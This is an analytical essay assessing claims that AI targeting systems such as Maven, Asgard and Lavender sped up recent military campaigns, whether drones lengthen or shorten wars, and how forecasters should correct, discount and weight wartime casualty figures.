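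The best argument for AI concerns moving targets. In 1991, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, analysts needed several hours to process intelligence about an Iraqi Scud missile launcher and get aircraft to it, and by then the launcher had always gone. Before the 2003 war, the Air Force set up a special team for such targets and rehearsed its work. Iran also has mobile missile launchers, and Cooper said AI tools could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. If the tools saved even two hours per launcher, they would have mattered a great deal.

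AI may also have helped prepare the target list. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. This doesn't contradict Caine, since his planners could have used Maven for months before the attack. But suggesting a target that analysts already knew about adds little, and nobody has published how many of the 1,000 were new. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones, who studies military targeting at Newcastle University, said the attack would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He offered no data, and the 1991 and 2003 campaigns suggest that at least the volume was possible without it.

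Central Command could help answer the question by releasing the date each target was first nominated and, for targets it found after 28 February, the time from detection to strike. For a partial comparison, the 2003 report lists 156 missions against urgent targets, such as leaders and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other moving or newly found targets. That is about 28 missions a day, excluding those against targets pilots found while patrolling. If US forces struck 200 such targets a day in Iran, faster targeting would be a likely reason, but if they struck 30, Maven probably contributed little to the total.

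### Do 20 people now do the work of 2,000?

This claim originated in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She wrote that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

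So the comparison comes from exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets that nobody lives near. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system. Probasco gives no measurement or reference for the comparison.

The figure of 2,000 probably covers far more than a targeting cell. The Air Force report puts the staff of the whole air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. These people also planned refuelling, managed the airspace and ran search and rescue for a campaign of more than 41,000 flights. If the 2,000 came from this count, the claim compares a team of 20 with an entire headquarters. A fair comparison would either count only the people who handled urgent targets in 2003 or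 add to the 20 everyone who supported them, including staff from the 21 or more companies that worked on Maven.

"Performance" is also vague. It could mean the time from detection to strike, the number of targets, or the share of correct decisions. If it meant the number of targets, it would be impressive for 20 people to match the 2003 centre's 28 urgent and moving targets a day, but that is far from running a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day.

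Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* relayed Probasco's comparison in 2024 and, like CSIS and Vision of Humanity (2026), linked it to the exercises. But Al Habtoor Research Centre (2026) applied the result to the Iran campaign, writing that 20 troops were doing the work of a 2,000-strong unit there. Its reference list includes a 3 March headline in The Times with the same claim.

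A goal reported in Probasco's paper changed in a similar way as others repeated it. Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Vision of Humanity wrote that Cooper had "seemingly confirmed" this was happening, although he had spoken only about processes that take seconds. US forces struck about 42 targets an hour on the first day and 14 an hour over the 38 days. They may have considered and rejected many more, but no official has published that number.

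### Britain's "72 hours to one hour"

The British claim is newer and rests on even less evidence. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, gave the keynote speech at a land warfare conference in London in June 2026 (British Army, *Chief of the General Staff*, 2026). According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), which cited Business Insider, he said that planning for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, used to take 72 hours and could now take one. He credited Asgard, the army's AI-powered targeting network, with the speedup.

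The previous month, a corps headquarters had tried Asgard in an exercise at Charing Cross station. *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), a report in the army's own magazine, *Soldier*, made the more modest claim that Asgard could turn days of staff work into hours. Neither account describes a timed trial or compares the quality of the plans. Walker's "can" may refer to the best case, and a plan that staff finish in an hour may leave out work that the 72-hour version included.

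Army Technology later wrote that AI completed a corps-level "battlefield analysis" in 60 minutes. This changed planning to analysis, which is only one part of planning, and presented a possibility as fact.

Even if Walker is exactly right, the corps will not fight 72 times as fast. If it needs 72 hours to plan an attack and 48 more to move troops and ammunition, cutting the planning to one hour reduces the total from 120 hours to 49, so the corps attacks about 2.4 times as fast. Walker also said that Asgard would let a corps hit ten times as many targets in a day, with munitions as the only limit. That limit is serious for any army without ten times as many shells and missiles.

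### From output to effect

The numbers of targets proposed and hours saved measure a system's output. A commander also needs to know whether the software identified the targets correctly, whether destroying them weakened the enemy, and how many civilians the strikes harmed. A system can propose more targets in less time and still make these results worse.

Few accuracy figures for Maven are public. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those results are old, and current models are very probably better, but the figures still illustrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If analysts label 100 objects, 84 labels are right and 16 are wrong. If software labels 1,000 objects in the same time at 60% accuracy, 600 are right and 400 are wrong.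 Output rises tenfold and correct labels about sevenfold, but people have 25 times as many errors to catch.

Central Command's sheets count targets "struck", so the totals don't show whether a strike destroyed anything. For ships, the sheets report over 155 damaged or destroyed by 6 April. Vision of Humanity cites the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths. Dividing that by 13,000 targets would not give a civilian death rate for US strikes, because Israel was bombing Iran at the same time.

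### Lavender's 90%

The best-known accuracy figure for military AI is 90%, for Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about their links to militant groups 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

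Checking a random sample is a good method, and better than anything published about Maven or Asgard. But the staff compared Lavender's answers with their own judgement, which probably drew on much of the same phone and surveillance data. If that data misled both Lavender and the staff, the check would count a wrong answer as correct. The 90% also depends on how broadly the army defined a militant. One officer said the system began to mark police and civil defence workers when the definition widened, so a rate from an early sample might not hold for a longer list.

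If the 90% figure did hold, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. But readers could easily take it to mean that the system classifies 90% of militants and 90% of other men correctly. If 30,000 of 500,000 men were militants, such a system would mark 27,000 militants and 47,000 other men, so only 36% of the men on its list would be militants. It could also be called "90% accurate", but it would wrongly mark tens of thousands more people than Lavender.

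The figure also does not cover what happened after Lavender marked someone, including whether the man was at home when the bomb fell and who was with him. Two officers said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike could therefore count as accurate and still kill mostly civilians.

The time saved came partly from checking less. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour each. An estimate that treats the difference as a gain from AI should also include the errors that a longer review would have caught.

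Lavender's error rate has since appeared in writing about Iran. The Al Habtoor Research Centre cites error rates of about 10% for targeting systems in earlier conflicts and suggests that hundreds of targets in Iran may have been errors. It does not name the system, but the number matches Lavender's. That rate is for linking people in Gaza to armed groups, so it is almost no evidence of how often Maven misidentifies buildings in Iran.

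### The school in Minab

On the campaign's first day, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported deaths range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images indicate that the two were separated in 2016, according to Vision of Humanity. The school had an active website and appeared on Google Maps.

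Accounts agree that US intelligence was out of date but disagree about the role of AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised a September Bloomberg report citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, although the article lists it as one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, but Army Technology presents it as fact that Maven mistook the school for a military compound.

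Bloomberg's reporting makes it likely that Maven played some part. But "recommended" could mean that the software identified the building as a target, or that it passed along an old entry from an intelligence database and ranked it highly. In the second case, the error was already in the database, and the question is whether a slower process would have caught it. Slower processes have missed such errors before. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong and US databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

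Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). That is a reasonable response to this failure, because software can quickly compare old records with recent images. AI could therefore have prevented the strike if someone had used it to check targets as well as find them.

One known error among 1,000 targets does not give an error rate of 0.1%. This one became known because it killed more than 100 children in a building that journalists could identify. A missile that hit an empty warehouse because of an equally old record would have been counted as a target struck. To estimate how often such errors happened, investigators would have to take a random sample of the 13,000 targets, including strikes that nobody complained about, and check whether each building was what the target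 list said it was.

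## Testing claims that drones and AI change how long wars last

An army that finds its targets in an hour instead of a day will not necessarily win sooner. Many analysts now argue that drones make wars longer, while others expect drones and AI to bring quicker victories. Both groups rely mostly on a few recent wars.

### Why drones could have either effect

In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) describe three ways drones prolong wars. Cheap drones give rebels air power, so governments can no longer defeat them quickly. Constant drone surveillance reveals troops massing for an attack, so neither side can break through. Foreign states can also intervene more easily because sending drones doesn't risk their own soldiers, and intervention tends to lengthen civil wars.

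Zaid Al-Ali, who has spent more than ten years supporting peace negotiations, adds a fourth claim in *Sabotage from Afar* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Mediators expect serious talks once both sides are suffering and neither can win. Al-Ali argues that drones spare their users many casualties, which can leave a "stalemate without the hurt". His argument may describe foreign sponsors well, but it fits Ukraine badly, since Russian casualties there reached a record in November 2026.

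The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which lasted 44 days, is the best-known example of a drone war that ended quickly. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Schwartz and colleagues accept the war as an exception and say drones can bring fast victories when the other side has few drones, weak air defences or poor tactics.

Drones might also end a war by persuading an opponent to give up. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that drones make threats more believable because they are cheap enough for a state to keep attacking for years (Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*). In the first theory, by contrast, the low cost lets a weak side hold out.

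The usual argument for AI shortening wars is that more targets mean a faster win. In *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that Israel could generate ten times as many targets in Gaza as before, partly because of AI. That war still lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025. It might have lasted longer without AI, but the case gives little support to the idea that target lists decide how long a war lasts.

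*It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) argues that civil wars are shorter when rebels are strong, because governments make concessions to them, and longer when rebels are too weak to win concessions but can survive in remote areas. If that is right, drones lengthen a war when they save rebels who would otherwise have been defeated, and shorten it when they turn rebels who could already survive into a serious threat. Knowing that drones help the weaker side is therefore not enough to predict whether they will lengthen or shorten a war.

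### Five wars and their counterfactuals

In late 2021, rebels from Ethiopia's Tigray region were advancing on the capital when the government bought armed drones from the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran. The drones attacked the rebels' supply trucks, and the rebels retreated. Small Wars Journal credits the drones with saving the army from collapse. Schwartz and colleagues think the drones also made the government less willing to negotiate. The two sides signed a peace agreement in November 2022, two years after the war began. If the capital had fallen in December 2021, the war might have ended a year earlier, in which case the drones lengthened it. But other armed groups might then have started a new war, so the drones may have shortened the fighting overall.

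Sudan's war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023. Bateman and Feldstein report that many people credit drones with helping the army retake Khartoum, and that Chinese-made drones then helped the RSF capture El Fasher, in Darfur. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* counts Sudan among the wars in which drones decisively changed who held territory. Schwartz and colleagues say drones have "arguably" made the war longer. Both claims could be true, because each side has used drones to take cities but neither has won the war.

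In Myanmar, rebels with home-made drones face a much better-armed military. Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* says that drones make victory more costly for the stronger side. But the military uses drones too, and Arnold concludes in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* that they have shaped the war but have not determined its course on their own. Myanmar had seen seven decades of fighting before 2021, so a long war there would be unsurprising even without drones.

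Ukraine is the most cited case of a drone stalemate, but the stalemate began before the drone build-up. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute describes 2023 and 2024 as grinding attrition, and dates the drone "kill zones" along the front to 2025. President Zelenskyy promised a million drones in December 2023, after that year's counteroffensive had failed and while shells were running short. The build-up therefore can't have caused the stalemate, but it may well have helped to preserve it, because Ukraine might have lost much more ground without a substitute for artillery.

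Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* cites Iran as evidence that drones prolong wars. Iran's drones halted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and its stock of drones and rockets let it withstand US strikes until rising petrol prices worried the Trump administration. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026, 109 days after the campaign began. But by this account, the drones hurt the stronger side enough to make it settle, which is Zegart's mechanism, so they may have shortened the war even though they prolonged Iran's resistance. The campaign is equally weak evidence that AI shortens wars, although US forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

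### What statistical studies have measured

Researchers have compared many civil wars to learn how weapons affect their length, but they have mostly studied tanks and other heavy weapons. *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Caverley and Sechser, 2017) measures the mechanisation of government armies as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) reports that more mechanised armies fought longer and less successful campaigns. The suggested reason is that soldiers who live in remote bases and travel in armoured vehicles rarely talk to civilians, so they don't learn who the rebels are.

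Mehrl tested part of this reasoning on conflicts from 1989 to 2016. More mechanised armies killed neither more nor fewer civilians, but the rebels they fought killed more. Mehrl thinks this suggests that mechanised armies fight better but know less, and considers the wider debate unresolved.

Mehltretter (2025), in *Governments’ and rebel groups’ armaments and their impact on civil conflict*, addressed the problem that governments may buy weapons because they expect a long war. He used an instrument, meaning something that influences the war only by changing a government's arms supply, and found that heavy weapons shortened wars fought far from the capital against weaker rebels. This doesn't necessarily contradict Caverley and Sechser, since a government can import tanks and aircraft without much changing its ratio of vehicles to soldiers.

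Neither result applies easily to drones. Like a tank crew, a drone pilot works far from the local people, but a drone can watch a village for hours. It isn't clear whether the distance or the surveillance would have the larger effect.

Balcells and Kalyvas, in *Does Warfare Matter*, found that guerrilla wars last longer than civil wars between conventional forces. Drones that let guerrillas hold a front line could therefore shorten a war, even while making it deadlier. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, found that the effect of outside help depends on its form. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *External Support and Civil War Termination*, wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received money as when they received other support. Foreign troops lengthened wars when they helped the government and shortened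 them when they helped the rebels. Giving drones is cheap and deniable, like giving money, but adds firepower directly, like sending troops, so the claim that drones prolong wars by making intervention easier needs its own test.

The research on drones themselves is thinner. Brendon Cannon of Khalifa University studied armed drones in sub-Saharan Africa with Ash Rossiter, and summarised the work in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*. They concluded that drones are unlikely to change the course of most wars there because distances are long, dust and forest hide targets, and trained crews are scarce. Turkey's TB2 drone has a range of about 300 km, and Ethiopia had to move its TB2s about that far north to reach Tigray. Cannon's summary doesn't measure how long the wars lasted, so it counts against claims that drones bring quick victories but provides little evidence on whether they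 prolong wars.

*The Myth of the Gamechanger* (2025), a Megatrends Afrika study of Mali, Chad and Sudan by Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, reached a similar view. It found that the effect of drones depended on whether both sides had them, how they fought, and the terrain. The MIT Center for International Studies describes a statistical comparison of 18 countries before and after they acquired armed drones, but it measures terrorist attacks and deaths. No study yet seems to measure how drones affect the length of wars.

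### Drones that arrive late

Simply comparing how long wars last with and without drones would be very misleading. Suppose 1,000 wars begin, and each has a 2% chance of ending in any month. Drones have no effect on that chance, and they reach only the wars still going after month 24.

| | Wars | Average length | Months of war observed | Endings per month of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before drones arrived | 384 | About 12 months | 19,210 (all wars, before drones) | 2% |
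| Received drones | 616 | 74 months | 30,790 (after drones arrived) | 2% |

If every war has a 2% chance of ending each month, and those that reach 24 months receive drones that have no effect, the wars with drones still last more than six times as long on average as those without. A war lasts another 50 months on average, however long it has already lasted, so the wars with drones average 74 months in total. The wars without drones are in that group only because they ended before drones arrived.

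The last two columns avoid the mistake by assigning each month of war, rather than each whole war, to the time before or after drones arrived. The first 24 months of a long war then count as months without drones. Wars ended at a rate of 2% per month in both groups, with 384 endings in 19,210 months and 616 in 30,790.

Ukraine closely resembles this example because drones arrived there in large numbers about two years into the war. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* comes close to making the same mistake when it notes that Sudan and the countries of the Sahel had 84% of Africa's drone strikes in 2024 and that their wars continue. Armies send drones where the fighting is heavy, so this pattern would appear whether drones lengthened wars, shortened them or had no effect.

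Leaving out unfinished wars distorts the comparison in the other direction. If a researcher studies the example after 48 months, 379 of the 616 wars with drones are still going. Excluding them because they have no end date reduces the average length of wars with drones from 74 months to about 36. Standard methods for studying durations keep unfinished wars and use the months observed so far. Studies that include the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar need these methods.

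A harder problem is that armies may turn to drones because a war is already deadlocked. Suppose 500 of the wars are deadlocked, with a 1% chance of ending each month, and 500 are open, with a 4% chance. Armies adopt drones only in the deadlocked wars still going after month 24, and the drones again have no effect. The monthly chance of a war ending is then 1% in months with drones and 2.6% in months without them. Even a careful researcher who counted months this way would wrongly conclude that drones had cut the monthly chance of ending by about 60%.

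To avoid this, a study could compare wars whose front lines had moved equally little before drones arrived. It could also look for an instrumental variable, as Mehltretter did. An export ban that cut off the supply of drones to some wars but not others might work, if the ban had nothing to do with how those wars were going.

Data for such a study are becoming available. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) lists when each state adopted any of 29 kinds of weapon, including armed drones, up to 2023. But the list covers only states, and Schwartz and colleagues report that 91 non-state groups had launched drone attacks by 2023. Rebel arsenals are also hard to document. Mehltretter searched for evidence of the weapons held by 345 rebel groups and found none for 75 of them.

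There are also few wars to study. If drones halved the monthly chance that a war ends, a study would need about 65 finished wars, split evenly between those with and without drones, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. If drones cut the chance by a quarter, a study would need about 380. There were drone attacks in 46 conflicts in 2021, and several of those have not ended. A first study could therefore detect only a large effect, and finding no effect would not show that drones make no difference.

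### End dates from attrition

Some forecasters calculate when one army will run out of soldiers instead of comparing wars. They usually subtract monthly recruits from monthly losses, then divide the size of the army by the result.

In May 2022 Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told Sky News that the war would reach a breaking point in the second half of August and that most of the fighting would be over by the end of the year. He pointed to Russia's heavy losses of men and armour but gave no calculation. His first prediction was nearly right, as Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv in early September. But on 21 September Russia called up 300,000 reservists, and the war is now in its fifth year.

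Anyone doing this calculation at the time would also have had misleading loss figures. By mid-May 2022, Kyiv was claiming more than 27,000 Russian dead, while Meduza and Mediazona later estimated about 20,000 for the whole year, counting only Russian nationals.

The same calculation applies to Zelenskyy's threshold of 50,000 Russian losses a month. Kyiv's count passed it in October, with 54,400, and again in November. The table shows how long Russia would take to lose half its troops in Ukraine at October's rate if it has 700,000 there and recruits 35,000 men a month, roughly its pace in 2025.

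| Assumption about October | Men lost for good | Monthly change in the army | Time until 350,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True losses are twice the count | 108,800 | −73,800 | 5 months |
| The count is right and nobody returns | 54,400 | −19,400 | 18 months |
| The count is right and a quarter return to duty | 40,800 | −5,800 | 5 years |
| True losses are half the count | 27,200 | +7,800 | Never |

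If the counts of Russian losses are twice the true number, the army is growing rather than shrinking. This would be true even in November, because half of that month's count of 68,104 is slightly less than 35,000. Smaller errors also matter, because the monthly change is the difference between two large numbers. Overstating October's losses by 10% would overstate the monthly shrinkage by about a third.

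An error of this size is possible. Ukraine's early claims about Russian deaths may have been twice the true number. Its recent claims look much more accurate, but the calculation depends on the number of men who never return, not on total casualties.

Even perfect loss figures would not show when the war will end. Nobody knows whether the Russian army would break at 350,000 men, at 500,000 or at no particular number. Russia can also raise its recruitment, as it did in 2022. If Robert Brovdi is right that a hidden mobilisation sent more men to the front in autumn 2026, those reinforcements both raised Ukraine's count and delayed the exhaustion date.

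### End dates from rates of advance

The other common method divides the territory an army still wants by the territory it takes each month. In late November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War calculated that Russia would need until August 2027 to take the rest of the Donetsk region if its pace stayed the same. The institute was arguing that a quick Russian victory was not inevitable, and it did not expect the pace to stay constant.

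That date is still in the future, but the forecast depends heavily on the assumed pace. If 5,000 square kilometres remain and an army takes 8 a day, it needs about 21 months. At 4 a day it needs 41 months, and at 16 a day it needs 10. Forecasts for the same front can therefore differ widely depending on whether they use the average pace over a good month or a whole year. The war might also continue after Donetsk was taken.

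A forecast from the Second World War shows what can go wrong. Planners of the Normandy landings expected to reach the German border in about May 1945. After the German front in France collapsed, the first American patrols crossed the border on 11 September 1944, about eight months early. That month the Combined Intelligence Committee, which advised the American and British chiefs of staff, judged that organised German resistance was unlikely to last beyond 1 December. The committee considered both Germany's losses and the speed of the advance, so both methods supported the same conclusion.

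The Allied armies had outrun their supplies of fuel and ammunition, and the Germans rebuilt their defences along the border. The front moved little for the rest of the autumn, and in December Germany launched a large counterattack in the Ardennes. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, about when Allied planners had originally expected to reach the border.

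## Weighting the figures in a forecast

The Allied committee that expected German resistance to collapse by December 1944 had reasonable figures for losses and the pace of the advance, but was still wrong by five months. Forecasters need such figures, but they can limit how much each one changes their forecast. One way is to state the question, decide whether the figure bears on it, adjust for known bias, discount repeated sources, widen the range, and then update the forecast.

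### The question, and whether the figure bears on it

Nobody could score a forecast of whether AI-guided drones will wear down the Russian army by the end of 2027, because it names no quantity. It contains at least two questions with numerical answers: how many Russian soldiers will die in 2027, and how many casualties Ukrainian drone crews will inflict per 100 strike missions. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported about 11 casualties per 100 missions in October 2026, so a forecaster could ask whether they will report 22 in any month of 2027.

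A figure bears on a question if it would probably have been different had the answer been different. By this test, the General Staff's record of 68,104 Russian losses in November 2026 is weak evidence about drone technology. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports that Moscow has repeatedly stepped up its attacks ahead of peace talks. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told him that Russian commanders near Dobropillia work to deadlines and can't break off a failed attack. Losses would therefore have been high even without better drones.

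Suppose the forecaster thinks there was a 50% chance of a record month if AI guidance had made drones much more effective, and a 40% chance if it had not. If the forecaster was 30% sure of the improvement before seeing the record, they should now be 35% sure. The record is much stronger evidence about how many Russians will die, and a forecaster can use it mainly for that.

### Adjusting for known bias

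In his evening address on 12 October 2026, President Zelenskyy said that Russia was losing around 200 soldiers killed a day near Dobropillia. Radford and colleagues estimated that Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice the true number of Russian deaths in the war's first year, with an interval of 1.0 to 3.4. Taking "nearly twice" as 1.9, the corrected claim is

200 / 1.9 ≈ 105 deaths a day

A larger exaggeration means fewer real deaths, so the upper end of the interval gives the lowest death count. Dividing 200 by 3.4 gives 59, and dividing it by 1.0 gives 200. The forecaster's figure is therefore 105 deaths a day, with a range of 59 to 200.

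Two older claims can be used to test whether this correction still works, because better evidence about both has since appeared.

| Ukrainian claim of Russian deaths | Claimed | Divided by 1.9 | Range | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 55,510 | 29,200 | 16,300–55,510 | About 20,000 in all of 2022 |
| July 2026 | Almost 700,000 | 368,000 | 206,000–700,000 | 490,000 registered by late September 2026, and 611,000 to 720,000 with unregistered deaths |

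The correction brought the 2022 claim closer to the truth but was too small. In 2026 it would have made a fairly accurate claim much too low. Kyiv now seems to overstate Russian deaths by a factor of about 1.0 to 1.2, after allowing for the two months between Zelenskyy's statement and the end of the leaked records.

Part of the change may come from a rise in the share of casualties who die, rather than from a change in honesty. Radford and colleagues estimated 2.9 Russian casualties for each death in the first year. A headquarters that counted every casualty as a death would then have overstated deaths by a factor of 2.9. If 70% of Russian casualties now die, as Ukrainian commanders say, the same practice would overstate deaths by a factor of only 1.4.

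The old factor suits the ministry's video counts even less, because it describes claims made before February 2023 and the points scheme that produces the counts began in August 2024. Errors from duplicates, lightly wounded men and unfilmed strikes differ from those in a headquarters estimate. The video counts also mix deaths with severe wounds. The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly 214,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* notes that most observers think the General Staff's total includes the missing and captured as well as the dead and wounded. Dividing November's 68,104 by 1.9 gives 35,800, which does not estimate any specific quantity.

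To use a video count, a forecaster has to guess how many casualties it misses and how many of its entries are false. In the two hypothetical cases in the section on counting strikes, the true number ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 times the recorded number. Applying that range to the 301,740 drone casualties recorded from January to 25 October gives about 270,000 to 388,000. The upper end exceeds the General Staff's total of about 372,000 for all weapons in the same period, so it is possible only if the General Staff missed casualties too.

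A bias estimate also applies only to the kind of claim it was estimated from. Radford and colleagues found no systematic bias in Ukrainian reports of Ukraine's own deaths. A forecaster who relied on that finding would not adjust Kyiv's figure of 55,000 deaths, although volunteers have the names of 106,285 Ukrainian dead.

### Discounting repeated sources

*Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (Militarnyi, 2026), *'One regiment a day'* (Rannou, 2026) and *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) all gave the same total on 1 December 2026. All three took it from the General Staff, so they count as one report.

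Most cases are less clear, because reporters add a little checking of their own or speak to a second official. A formula from statistics handles these. If *n* reports have errors that correlate with one another at *ρ*, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1. A hundred are worth 1.11. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that adding more such reports can never take the total above 1 divided by the correlation.

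The relevant correlation between two sources is between their errors, or how likely a mistake in one is to appear in the other. Similar numbers alone are no reason to discount the sources, since two accurate sources will also agree. Nobody can measure this correlation for wartime reports, so the forecaster has to choose a value. About 0.9 or higher is reasonable for reports that rest on the same record, and perhaps 0.2 for a hospital series and a video count. Two reports with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 1.7 independent reports, which is more than ten newspapers repeating one briefing.

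A respected publisher's name makes a figure harder to weight. Many armies grade intelligence on two scales, one for the source's reliability and one for the information's credibility. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), a study for the US Army by Baker, McKendry and Mace, found that soldiers usually gave matching grades on both, so information from a reliable source tended to look credible. The same habit would lead a reader to trust a casualty share more once a British minister or a Latvian intelligence service had repeated it.

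### Widening the range

Published ranges are often too narrow to use in a forecast. Vesco and colleagues point out that the low and high estimates in the Uppsala database are not confidence bounds, and readers could easily mistake CSIS's range of 400,000 to 450,000 Russian deaths for a confidence interval. The size of past errors in careful estimates is a better guide to how wide a forecast's range should be.

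| Estimate of Russian deaths | Published | Later evidence | Later figure divided by published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues, first year | 76,687 | About 47,000 by mid-2023, Russian nationals only | 0.6 |
| CSIS, to June 2026 | 400,000–450,000 | Roughly 530,000–660,000 | 1.2–1.6 |

The CSIS row uses the journalists' totals for late September minus 60,000 to 80,000 deaths for the summer. Two cases are too few to settle on an error factor, and the later figures are also estimates, but both misses were by a factor of up to about 1.6, one too high and one too low. Multiplying and dividing the middle of CSIS's range by 1.6 gives 266,000 to 680,000. This range is uncomfortably wide, but it contains the later figures, unlike CSIS's published range.

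Known minimums or maximums can then narrow the range again. For example, the estimate of 700,000 dead by late September, divided by 1.6, gives a low end of about 440,000. But the four news teams whose counts Meduza compared each found at least 474,000 registered war deaths in the leaked records, so the range should start at 474,000.

The upper figure is harder to establish. According to Farrell (2026), in *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000*, Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 missing Russian soldiers since 2023, and fewer than 10% of them later turned out to be alive. If 90% of the 160,000 are dead and none of those deaths is yet registered, they add 144,000 to the 490,000, for a total of 634,000. The estimate of 700,000 would then include tens of thousands of men whom the volunteers have not documented as missing. That is plausible, since no volunteer list is complete, but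 that part of the total depends on the model.

### Updating

The last step asks how likely a figure's publication was if the claim behind it is true, and how likely if it is false. Suppose a claim that AI guidance has tripled hit rates seems as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the chance that somebody publishes an impressive figure is 0.9. If it is false, the chance is still 0.6, because a good day on a test range or a few enthusiastic crews would supply one. After the figure appears, the probability that the claim is true is

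0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The figure should raise the forecast by ten percentage points. If the figure had only a 0.1 chance of being published when the claim was false, the same calculation would give a 90% probability that the claim is true. How much a figure should change a forecast depends almost entirely on how likely it was to be published even if the claim were false.

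Repeated claims distort a forecast most at this step. Starting from even odds, a forecaster who treats ten such reports as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and becomes 98% sure. Counting them as 1.1 independent reports gives 61%.

The absence of a published figure is also evidence. Suppose a figure would be published with a probability of 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Silence then has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and it should lower a 50% belief in the claim to 20%. Military secrecy makes silence much weaker evidence. If a ministry would publish guided drones' hit rate with a probability of only 0.3 when it was high and 0.2 when it was low, its silence would lower a 50% belief that the rate was high only to 47%.

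Some series, such as the General Staff's, appear every month whatever the figures are. The release of a new figure is therefore not evidence, and the forecaster should instead ask how likely that particular number was under each possible answer to the forecast question.

Research on forecasting accuracy suggests that even a move from 50% to 60% is worth making. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that forecasters who changed their estimates often and by small amounts did better than those who made large, rare changes. Neither study was about casualty figures, and forecasters in a tournament choose when to update. But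 a monthly series of doubtful quality is the sort of evidence that should lead to many small changes.

### When a trend deserves more weight than a level

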